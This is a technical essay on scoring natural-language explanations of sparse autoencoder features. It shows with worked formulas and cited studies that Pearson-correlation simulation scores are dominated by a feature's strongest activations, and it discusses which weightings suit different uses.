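# Correlation scores for feature explanations and the dominance of peak activations

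## How an explanation of a feature is written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts of another language model respond to. One part may respond to closing brackets, another to text about broken records, and a single model can have millions of such parts, far more than people could describe by hand. To check a description, researchers often have a second model read it and predict how strongly the part will respond to each word of some new text. A program then computes the correlation between the predictions and the measured responses. Researchers usually take a high correlation to mean a good description, but it is least clear whether they are right for parts that respond to very little text.

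### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. The outputs of single neurons are poor units to describe, though they are the obvious choice. In an example from Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, one neuron in a small model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mixture that no short description covers. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns.

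A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that learns to pull these patterns apart. It rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few active patterns out of a large stock. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the internal state at one token is a vector $\mathbf{x}$, and the autoencoder computes

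$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c}.$$

Training sets the matrix $M$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the attempt to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from the entries of $\mathbf{c}$. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1 .$$

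The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $\mathbf{c}$, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. If an entry does little to reconstruct the state at a given token, it adds more to the second term than it removes from the first, so training drives it to zero there.

Each entry of $\mathbf{c}$ is a feature, and its value on a token is the feature's activation. A firing is a token on which the activation is above zero, and the feature is silent on all other tokens. There are usually more features than neurons. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yields more than 4,000 features.

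A typical feature is inactive on nearly all tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty term and kept only the $k$ largest activations at each token, setting the rest to zero. With 131,072 features and $k = 128$, both settings from their experiments, the average feature fires on 1 token in 1,024.

Neuronpedia, a public website that shows features beside the texts they fire on, has a rarer feature still, which fires on 0.036% of tokens, about 1 in 2,800. Its strongest listed activation is 41.5, on the word "record" in a sentence about a world record for visiting stations in London. One of the explanations on the page, "references to world records, particularly those associated with Guinness", fits most of the listed firings above 30 but none of the four weakest, which are all below 8. Of those four, one is on "police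 records", two are on the verb "recorded", and one is on a team that has the same record as its rival. A second feature on Neuronpedia, active on 0.119% of tokens, reaches 43 on "record" and about 10 on "historic" and "unprecedented", which look like fainter cases of the same idea. A low activation alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a token is a fainter case of the same idea or a different idea.

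### Explain, simulate, correlate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the scoring procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They built it for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a small model even by that year's standards. Researchers working on SAEs then adapted it for features with few changes.

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team first ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, they then picked the five excerpts that contained its highest single activations.

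The explainer model, GPT-4, received those five excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and wrote a short explanation of what makes the neuron fire. The excerpts include a weak activation only if it occurs within a few dozen tokens of a very strong one, so even before scoring, this step naturally favors explanations that cover little besides the peaks.

The simulator, also GPT-4 in the original work, then receives the explanation and some fresh excerpts without their activations. It is also told that activations run from 0 to 10 and that most of them will be 0. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number on that scale, and the predicted activation is the probability-weighted average. If it puts half its probability on 0 and half on 6, the prediction is 3. Because the simulator is not given the true activations, any success it has must in principle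 come from the explanation.

The last step is to compute the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, called the simulation score. The OpenAI team also had a more direct test, which was to replace a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measure how much the model's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, call this test the gold standard and explain that the team mostly didn't use it because it is resource-intensive and the correlation had proved a reasonable proxy.

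For SAE features, Cunningham and colleagues ran a smaller version. They took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, rescaled the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and found the 20 fragments with the highest activations. GPT-4 wrote the explanation from five of these. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature's activations on another five of the top fragments and five random ones (top-and-random sampling), which gives 640 scored tokens per feature. They skipped a feature if its activation varied within fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the rarest features have no score. Among the first five features of one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no correlation.

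Explanations of neurons also usually scored low. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the model and reported that the vast majority scored poorly, though a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. When Lee and colleagues reran the original explanation prompt on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as explainer and a GPT-3.5 model as simulator, the average score was about 0.12.

### What the correlation measures

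This example uses the sentence "Police records show she broke the world record", with each word as one token, and a feature much like the first one from Neuronpedia. The values below are invented and use the 0 to 10 scale. The simulator receives the explanation "references to world records".

| Token | True activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 0 | 0 |
| records | 2 | 0 |
| show | 0 | 0 |
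| she | 0 | 0 |
| broke | 0 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| world | 0 | 2 |
| record | 10 | 9 |

Real scoring uses many excerpts. The program pools all their tokens into one long list and computes a single correlation over it, which is different from averaging the correlations of the separate excerpts. (An excerpt on which the feature stays silent has no correlation of its own, but its tokens still count in the pool.) Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out the formula that OpenAI's code uses. With $a_i$ for the true activation on token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages over the whole pool, it is

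$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}} .$$

In the example, both averages are 1.5. The numerator is 72 and the two sums of squares are 86 and 68, so $r = 72/\sqrt{86 \times 68} \approx 0.94$. This is very high compared with the published scores, even though the simulator completely missed one of the feature's two firings.

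The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions. Chen proves that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves $r$ unchanged. The simulator can therefore use a scale of 0 to 10 without any conversion, even though the feature's own activations may run to 41. But a high score doesn't show that any prediction is the right size. If we halved all the simulated values in the table and added 3, the simulator would predict an activation of 3 on "Police", "show", "she" and "the", where the feature is inactive, and the score would still be 0.94.

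### Precision and recall

A more familiar way to judge an explanation is to treat it as a classifier that predicts whether the feature fires on each token. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the explanation predicts.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, illustrates precision and recall with a feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text contains "stop" 20 times: 4 times after "don't", 4 times after "won't", and 12 times elsewhere. The feature fires on the 8 that follow "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, because it predicts that the feature fires on all 20. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 8/20, or 0.4. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow. It predicts only 4 firings, all correct, which gives a precision of 1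 and a recall of 4/8, or 0.5.

The OpenAI team found a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation saying that it fired on every "stop" still got a high simulation score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the score depends disproportionately on recall, and they expect such failures to become more severe as SAEs grow and features become sparser and more specific. EleutherAI agrees about the bias. Partly in response, it developed two tests that take less compute: detection, in which a model judges whole texts, and fuzzing, in which it judges marked tokens.

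"Recall" needs a qualification here, because recall counts every firing once, whatever its strength. If a prediction of 5 or more in the table above counts as a predicted firing, only "record" qualifies, so precision is 1 and recall is one half. A different simulator, working from the explanation "police records", might predict 9 on "records" and 0 everywhere else. Its precision and recall would be the same, but its correlation with the true activations would be 0.06, against 0.94 for the first. Each simulator predicts one of the two firings, and nearly all of the difference in score comes from which one it predicts.

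OpenAI interpreted scores of 0.8 or higher as a sign that the explanation captures, in GPT-4's judgment, most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Later work often drops the restriction to top activations. Cunningham and colleagues call the same correlation the feature's interpretability score and use it to rank SAEs against other ways of finding features. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test. It treated each OpenAI explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all the texts that fit the description and on no others, and found high error rates even for the most confident explanations. The error rate alone doesn't show whether the explanations leave out weak activations or wrongly include tokens that don't activate the neuron. It therefore remains unclear whether a high simulation score means that an explanation fits the feature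 as a whole or only its strongest activations.

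## How much of the correlation the strongest activations carry

In the eight-word example, one simulator caught only the stronger firing, with an activation of 10, and scored 0.94, even though it also predicted small activations on two words where the feature didn't fire. The other caught only the weaker firing, with an activation of 2, and scored 0.06. The squares of the activations, 100 and 4, come much closer to explaining this gap than the activations themselves. The strongest activations also dominate the score on large samples of text, and the usual way of choosing which texts to score on adds to the effect. The calculations here therefore use an even sample, in which every token of ordinary text has the same chance of inclusion.

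### Each firing counts by its square

The example is a made-up feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000, close to the average rate in the SAE of Gao and colleagues. When it fires, its activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so half of the firings lie below 0.69, one in ten lies above 2.3, and one in a hundred lies above 4.6. The exponential shape is an assumption that keeps the formulas short. Researchers have informally noticed exponential tails in the activations of single neurons, but the results below are calculated, not measured. Here, "peak" means the strongest tenth of firings, and "weak" means the weaker half.

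Averaged over all tokens, the feature's activation is only 0.001. The Pearson formula subtracts this average from every activation, and for such a rare feature the subtraction changes almost nothing. In 1,000 tokens, the 999 silent ones add about $999 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.001$ to the sum of squared deviations. The one firing adds about 2, because the average square of an exponential variable with mean 1 is 2. If the predictions are also zero on nearly all tokens, both averages drop out and leave

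$$r \approx \frac{\sum_i a_i \hat{a}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \hat{a}_i^2}} .$$

Tokens where the feature doesn't activate add nothing to the numerator or to the first sum in the denominator. They affect the score only if the simulator wrongly predicts an activation on them, which increases the second sum and lowers the score.

Suppose now that a simulator predicts exactly the right activation on some of the firings and zero on all the others. Write $S$ for the share of $\sum a_i^2$ that lies on the firings it gets right. The numerator is then $S\sum a_i^2$, and so is the sum of squared predictions, which gives

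$$r \approx \frac{S\sum_i a_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{S\sum_i a_i^2}} = \sqrt{S}.$$

For the example feature, firings above a level $t$ account for a share $e^{-t}(t^2 + 2t + 2)/2$ of the sum of squares. The strongest tenth of firings ($t = 2.3$) accounts for about 60%, and the stronger half ($t = 0.69$) accounts for 97%. The strongest hundredth accounts for 16%, about five times as much as the weaker half, which accounts for about 3%.

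A simulator that is exact on the stronger half and predicts zero on the weaker half therefore scores $\sqrt{0.97}$, or about 0.98. One that does the reverse scores 0.18. Both have a precision of 1 and a recall of one half. Even a simulator that is exact on only the strongest tenth and predicts zero on the rest scores 0.77.

Some of this dominance is unavoidable because strong activations are larger by definition, but squaring increases it considerably. If each firing counted in proportion to its activation, the strongest tenth would account for 33% of the total and the weaker half for 15%.

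Very few tokens therefore determine the score. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the example feature fires about 100 times, and roughly ten of those firings account for 60% of the sum of squares. Many real features are much rarer. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, collected activations over 10 million tokens for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. In the SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times. If the activations of such a feature were exponentially distributed, about 20 of the 10 million tokens would account for most of its score.

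### What a perfect on/off prediction scores

The simulators above predicted the exact size of every activation they detected, which is a generous assumption. An explanation such as "references to world records" helps a simulator find the tokens on which a feature fires, but gives little information about how strongly the feature fires on each. A more realistic ideal simulator would predict 1 on every token where the feature fires and 0 on every other token.

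Its score has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the share of tokens on which the feature fires, $m$ the mean of the nonzero activations, $s$ their standard deviation, and $k = s/m$. The true activations have mean $pm$ and the predictions have mean $p$, so their covariance is

$$pm - p \cdot pm = p(1-p)\,m .$$

The variance of the predictions is $p(1-p)$. The variance of the activations is

$$p(m^2 + s^2) - p^2m^2 = p\,m^2(1 - p + k^2).$$

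Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+k^2}} .$$

Chen proves the same formula for a guess that marks only the middle token of each excerpt, and presents it as following from older statistical results, including a 1954 paper on correlating a binary variable with a continuous one.

For a rare feature, $p$ is negligible and a perfect on/off prediction scores close to $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which depends only on how widely the nonzero activations spread around their mean. The score is 0.89 at $k = 0.5$, 0.71 at $k = 1$, and 0.45 at $k = 2$. An exponential distribution has $k = 1$, so predicting exactly when the example feature fires scores 0.71, below the 0.8 that OpenAI used as its mark of a good explanation. A perfect on/off prediction reaches 0.8 only when $k$ is 0.75 or less.

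The formula can also be used to test a claim that Paulo and colleagues make in arguing for a different kind of score. They hold that an explanation should work as a classifier that separates text on which the feature fires from text on which it doesn't, because SAE features are so sparse that a two-valued predictor could capture most of a feature's variance. Their predictor outputs the mean nonzero activation $m$ where it expects the feature to fire and zero elsewhere. Using $m$ in place of 1 leaves the correlation unchanged, and the share of the variance that this predictor captures is the squared correlation, about $1/(1+k^2)$ for a rare feature. This is 80% at $k = 0.5$, 50% at $k = 1$ and 20% at $k = 2$.

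So the claim is true of features whose nonzero activations have a standard deviation smaller than their mean, and false of the rest. For the example feature, the two are equal. Sparsity, the reason Paulo and colleagues give, contributes little. With $k = 1$, an on/off predictor captures 47% of the variance of a feature that fires on one token in ten. Making the feature a hundred times rarer raises that to 50%, the maximum for this $k$. Paulo and colleagues compare the activations to a mixture of a spike at zero and another distribution for the nonzero values. The comparison is good, but an on/off predictor captures none of the variation among the nonzero values, which is most of the variance for a rare feature with widely spread activations.

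Paulo and colleagues add that simulation scoring on such sparse features mostly depends on finding the tokens with nonzero activations. If that were right, an explanation that finds all of those tokens should score higher than one that finds a tenth of them.

### Three explanations of the example feature

This is not necessarily so, as three explanations of the example feature show. Each predicts 1 where it applies and 0 elsewhere. The peak-only explanation covers only the strongest tenth of the firings. The complete explanation covers every firing and no tokens on which the feature is silent. The too-broad explanation covers every firing, plus nine silent tokens for each one.

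For predictions of this kind, the approximate formula for the score simplifies to $M\sqrt{n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the explanation covers per firing of the feature and $M$ is the average true activation on those tokens. The 2 is again the average squared activation of a firing.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | $n$ | $M$ | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
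| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Too-broad | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

The peak-only explanation misses 90% of the firings but scores 0.03 higher than the explanation that covers them all. That margin is too small to mean much. The more important result is that covering the other 90% of firings does not raise the complete explanation's score.

This happens because the prediction is constant while the activations vary widely in size. Predicting 1 on a weak firing adds as much to $\sum \hat{a}_i^2$ as predicting 1 on a strong one, but much less to the numerator. When an on/off prediction already covers many tokens, adding another firing raises the correlation only if its activation is more than half the average over the tokens already covered. The firings covered by the peak-only explanation average 3.3, so adding any firing below about 1.65 would lower its score, and about 80% of all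 firings are that weak. The best on/off prediction for the example feature covers only the firings above 1, the strongest 37%, and scores 0.86. An explanation that covered only the strongest 8% of firings would score about the same as the complete one.

If the simulator can also predict how strongly a feature fires, the complete explanation outscores the peak-only one. With every activation predicted exactly, the complete explanation would score 1 and the peak-only one at most 0.77, so ignoring nine firings out of ten would lower the score by less than a quarter. A simulator that only separates the strongest tenth of firings from the rest, and predicts the correct average for each group, scores 0.89. The ranking in the table therefore applies to explanations that describe when a feature fires but not how strongly. A fuller explanation, such as "world records, and more weakly other uses of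 the word 'record'", could earn credit for its extra coverage.

Over-breadth lowers the score much more. The too-broad explanation has a precision of 0.1, and its score is the complete explanation's 0.71 multiplied by the square root of that precision, or about 0.22. For the neuron for "don't stop" and "can't stop", an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored high, largely because the OpenAI team computed that score on a mix of top and random excerpts.

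Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) judge the Pearson correlation much more favourably in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They tested 18 ways of scoring an explanation by corrupting the correct labels for a unit, which list the inputs where the concept is present. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, and the extra-labels test adds wrong ones at random until there are twice as many. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. On real units from vision and language models, the correlation over evenly sampled data fell for more than 99% of units in both tests. Unlike the drop in plain accuracy, this drop did not fade for rarely active units. The correlation was also the best metric for telling correct explanations from incorrect ones on units whose function was already known.

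These results are consistent with the table, because the missing-labels test deletes labels at random. A random half of the example feature's firings has the same average activation as the whole. An explanation covering only that half scores 0.50, below the complete explanation's 0.71, so the correlation passes the test. If the test deleted the labels of the weaker half instead, the score would rise from 0.71 to 0.85, and the correlation would fail.

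The theoretical version of the test could not have revealed this, because Oikarinen and colleagues simulate units that are either on or off, which have no weak activations to leave out. With $k = 0$, the score of an on/off prediction for a rare unit is the square root of precision times recall, which is a sensible balance of the two.

Their recommendation therefore holds for explanations whose omissions are unrelated to activation strength. Ordinary explanations probably don't meet this condition, because the explainer usually works from the excerpts with the highest activations. On the example feature, an explanation that covers a random tenth of the firings scores 0.22, the same as the too-broad explanation, while one that covers the strongest tenth scores 0.74.

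### How the order depends on the spread

Much of this depends on the assumed exponential shape. If the example feature still fires on 1 token in 1,000 but its activations are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the mean is still 1 but $k$ drops to 0.58. The peak-only explanation then scores 0.52 and the complete one 0.87. The table also includes the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the activation is normal and a few activations are far larger than the rest.

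| Nonzero activations | $k$ | Share of squares in the strongest tenth | Peak-only | Complete | Too-broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 2 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Half-normal | 0.76 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Exponential | 1 | 60% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Lognormal | 2 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

Among these four shapes, the ranking of the peak-only and complete explanations reverses somewhere between $k = 0.76$ and $k = 1$. For the lognormal feature, the complete explanation scores far lower than the peak-only one, although it is correct about every token.

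Leaving out some weak firings raises the correlation score more consistently than describing only the peak does. Even when the activations are spread evenly, an on/off explanation that omits the weakest third of firings scores 0.94, against 0.87 for the complete one. In all four rows, an explanation that covers only the stronger half of firings scores higher than one that covers them all.

The row closest to real SAE features is harder to identify. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, by default draws the strength of each firing from a normal distribution and sets negative values to zero. If that distribution is centred on zero, the nonzero values are half-normal, as in the table. If its mean is well above its standard deviation, $k$ is smaller and an on/off prediction does better. But this default is a design choice rather than a measurement of real features,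 and the benchmark also allows other distributions. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that the activations of real features often have distributions with several peaks, especially in the model's early layers. A single curve is therefore unlikely to fit all real features.

Anthropic published measurements that come closer to a direct test. For a few features of its small model, the team wrote simple rules for identifying a certain kind of text from a token's characters, then correlated the rules' on/off output with the true activations. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation was 0.74 for a feature that responds to Arabic script. It was 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew, and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

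These scores would imply values of $k$ of about 0.9 and 0.75, close to the exponential and half-normal rows, if the Arabic and DNA rules matched the firings exactly, but they do not. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the first feature fires, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active and 98% of those where the activation is above 5. The rule therefore misses mainly weak firings, which can raise the correlation. It also applies to some Arabic tokens on which the feature does not fire, which lowers the correlation. These two errors shift the estimate of $k$ in opposite directions, and the measured 0.74 is roughly the score that either the complete or the peak-only explanation of an exponential feature would get.

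Anthropic attributes most of the low score for base64 to a different cause, a rule that is too broad. The rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE has a separate feature. The too-broad explanation fails in the same way, and the correlation detects this kind of failure on an even sample.

A feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, suggests how many firings a plausible explanation can miss. Its strongest activations are on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic named it after the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, points out that the text at the median firing is irrelevant to the bridge, according to ratings Anthropic had a language model produce. An explanation that mentions only the bridge would then miss about half of the firings or more, mostly weak ones. If the feature's activations were exponentially distributed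 and the explanation missed exactly the weaker half of the firings, a simulator that got all the others right would still score 0.98.

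## Deciding how much weak activations should count

The Pearson correlation gives the weaker half of the example feature's firings 3% of the total weight and the strongest tenth 60%. Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Every firing should count equally if the goal is to count how often a concept occurs, but someone rebuilding the model's internal state from explanations can ignore most of the weak firings with little loss of accuracy. Every metric weights firings in some way, so it makes sense to decide on the purpose before choosing one.

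### Why squared weights suit reconstruction

An SAE rebuilds the internal state by adding up, for each active feature, its activation $f$ times a fixed vector $\mathbf{d}$. Removing one feature at one token takes $f\mathbf{d}$ out of the sum. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the error that the SAE already made on that token, the new error is $\mathbf{e} + f\mathbf{d}$, and its squared length is greater than before by

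$$f^2\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 2f\,\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d}.$$

The first term grows with the square of the activation. The second can be positive or negative on any one token, but training determines its average. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a loss for Claude 3 Sonnet that adds to the squared error a penalty of $\lambda f\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert$ for each active feature, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once training has converged, no small change to $\mathbf{d}$ lowers this loss, so the average of $2f\,\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ equals the average penalty. Removing the feature saves that penalty, which cancels the second term on average, so the total loss rises by the average of $f^2\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2$.

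These same squares also dominate the Pearson correlation. If a feature matters because of what it adds to the reconstruction, the strongest tenth of the example feature's firings accounts for about 60% of its value. But the second term cancels only over all of a feature's firings together. It may not cancel over the weak firings alone, where it can be relatively large because it grows with $f$ rather than $f^2$.

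The argument also applies to explanations. If simulated activations replace the true ones, missing a firing adds an error of roughly its squared activation, so missing one firing of 3 adds about as much error as missing 36 firings of 0.5.

A small share of the squared error can still contain information that affects the model's predictions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few extremely large values put most of the variance of the internal state along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. They then trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed and added it back to the output. In the models where that direction dominated, replacing the original state with the new SAEs' output disrupted predictions by up to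 44% less. This result concerns directions in the internal state rather than strong and weak firings of one feature, but squaring gives large values extra weight in both cases. Weak firings that account for 3% of a feature's sum of squares could therefore account for more than 3% of its effect on the model's predictions.

Activations can instead be weighted by their effect on the model's output. In its one-layer model, Anthropic could make a strong case that a feature's effect on the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. Under this weighting, weak activations count for considerably more than they do under squaring. For larger models, Anthropic says the link between large activations and large effects rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments, with no watertight proof.

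### What a weak firing may be

Another reason to discount weak activations is that many of them may be noise. Because a model's patterns for different concepts overlap, a strongly active feature can cause weak activations in others. Templeton and colleagues list this interference as one possible reason their features fit their descriptions less well at low activations.

The SAE may also have learned a direction slightly different from the one the researchers wanted. Anthropic suggests that such a feature would behave inconsistently at low activations. Suppose the learned direction is tilted by 15 degrees from the direction for world records towards an unrelated, perpendicular direction for music. A sentence with strength 10 in the world-record direction would activate the feature at 9.7, and a sentence with strength 10 in the music direction would activate it at 2.6. All the strongest activations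 would be about world records, but if music is much more common in the text, most activations would be about music.

If that is what happened, "references to world records" is a good name for the concept the SAE came close to finding, but a poor description of the feature it learned. A researcher looking for concepts in the model may reasonably ignore the weak activations that this explanation misses, but one who plans to use this particular feature can't.

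Weak activations can also be meaningful for other reasons. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a low activation may reflect low confidence that a concept is present, or that a feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ones. They add that the description may be slightly wrong in a way that is easiest to see at low activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature that activates most strongly on nuclear weapons, while its weaker activations seem to concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle, and only some of its weaker activations are on spacecraft.

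A common way to check whether small activations are noise is to set them to zero and see whether anything gets worse. Templeton and colleagues report that this can make the remaining low activations fit their descriptions better without adding much reconstruction error. But the small increase in error doesn't show that the deleted activations were noise. They make up so little of the sum of squares that removing them would barely change squared error even if they were meaningful.

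### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet is the best-known example of a feature whose name fits its peak activations. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the description cleanly identified the text that activated the feature, and a 2 meant that it was loosely related to that text or related to nearby words. A 1 meant that it was vaguely related or related to a more distant part of the passage, and a 0 meant that it was irrelevant to the whole passage.

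The ratings were high for the strongest activations. They fell at weaker activations, where the feature also fired on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye from the published graph that the feature's name describes it well only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of its firings. If so, the name resembles the peak-only explanation of the example feature.

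A broader name, such as "landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge", would cover some of the rest, but probably not most of it. A passage about Alcatraz should score at least 1 for its vague connection to the bridge, but according to the post's reading of the graph, the median firing scores 0.

The post also objects that the feature pages take their examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation rather than from equal shares of the firings. If the example feature's activations ran from 0 to 10 and a page divided them into ten intervals of width 1, the lowest interval would hold 63% of the firings and the highest fewer than 1 in 10,000. A reader who saw equally many examples from each interval would greatly overestimate the strength of a typical firing.

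Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about the low ratings, because they expected very weak activations to mean little and the largest ones to affect behaviour most. They also tested the feature's name by steering. When they held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The name taken from the peaks was evidently right for steering, which uses activations far above anything in ordinary text, but we learn little from this test about what the feature does when it activates at a typical strength.

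### A test on vision neurons

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect comes from its strong activations. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Each unit was a channel, which produces a grid of activations for each image, and they ranked the images by the average over that grid.

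They then set each channel to zero, one at a time, and measured the impact on every image as the average of the changes in accuracy and loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. They added up the absolute impacts over the images with the highest activations and divided by the sum over all images. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Images with the highest activations | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all channels |
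|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Strong activations matter more than weak ones, especially late in the network, but they account for a minority of the total impact. One established method of explaining vision neurons uses only the 15 images with the strongest activations, which account for about 0.26% of the impact. The half of the images with the weakest activations accounts for more than a fifth.

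The test adds absolute values, so it counts a harmful change as much as a helpful one, and small random changes don't cancel. The figures therefore show where the channel alters the output, but some of the impact at low activations could come from interference that worsens the network's performance.

An explanation of the peaks can miss what a channel responds to more weakly. For example, one channel activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. The older methods that Oikarinen and Weng tried described only the snow.

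The percentages are shares of all images, so they do not carry over to SAE features. The example feature has zero activation on 999 tokens in 1,000, and setting it to zero on those tokens changes nothing, so the top 0.1% of tokens would account for all of its impact. A comparable test would have to rank only the tokens on which the feature fires. Oikarinen and Weng did not run such a test on SAE features.

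SAEs may give a different result because they are meant to separate concepts that share a neuron, so snow and dogs might well end up as two features. In 2026, while discussing the limits of a study on vision models, the same researchers remarked that SAE features have more unified meanings and can be better described by highly activating inputs alone. This was an opinion, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence against treating it as a general rule.

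There is less direct evidence for SAE features. Anthropic removed its Arabic-script feature from two sets of passages, one with about half the activation of the other. The model's predictions of Arabic text got worse in both sets, and more so where the activation was higher. But half of a strong activation is still fairly strong, so this result provides little evidence about the weakest activations.

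Another result from Oikarinen and Weng supports using the correlation. They replaced channels in the last block of ResNet-50 with simulated activations and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Their own explanations averaged 0.07, with an average correlation of 0.38. Across all the explanation methods, the score rose roughly with the square of the correlation. The correlation therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to how well an explanation can stand in for the unit, at least on an even sample of images.

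### What different uses need

We can compare the weights that suit four uses on the example feature. The alarm in the table goes off at an activation of 2.3 or more, a level that only the strongest tenth of firings reach.

| Use | Weight of each firing | Share of strongest tenth | Share of weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the internal state | Activation squared | 60% | 3% |
| Estimating a proportional effect on the output | Activation | 33% | 15% |
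| Counting occurrences | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Alarm at 2.3 | 1 at or above 2.3, otherwise 0 | 100% | 0% |

When a feature is used as an alarm, its activations below the cut-off don't affect whether a given warning is correct. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers shutting down an AI system if its "code error" feature fires too much. That feature also fires on many things other than code errors, so an alarm triggered by any firing would go off too often. A higher cut-off would remove false alarms but miss errors that produce only weak activations. The explanation therefore has to be accurate above the cut-off, and the designer also needs to know how often real errors fall below it. Measuring this requires a separate set of texts known to contain errors, because an explanation can be entirely right about strong activations without showing how often errors produce weak ones.

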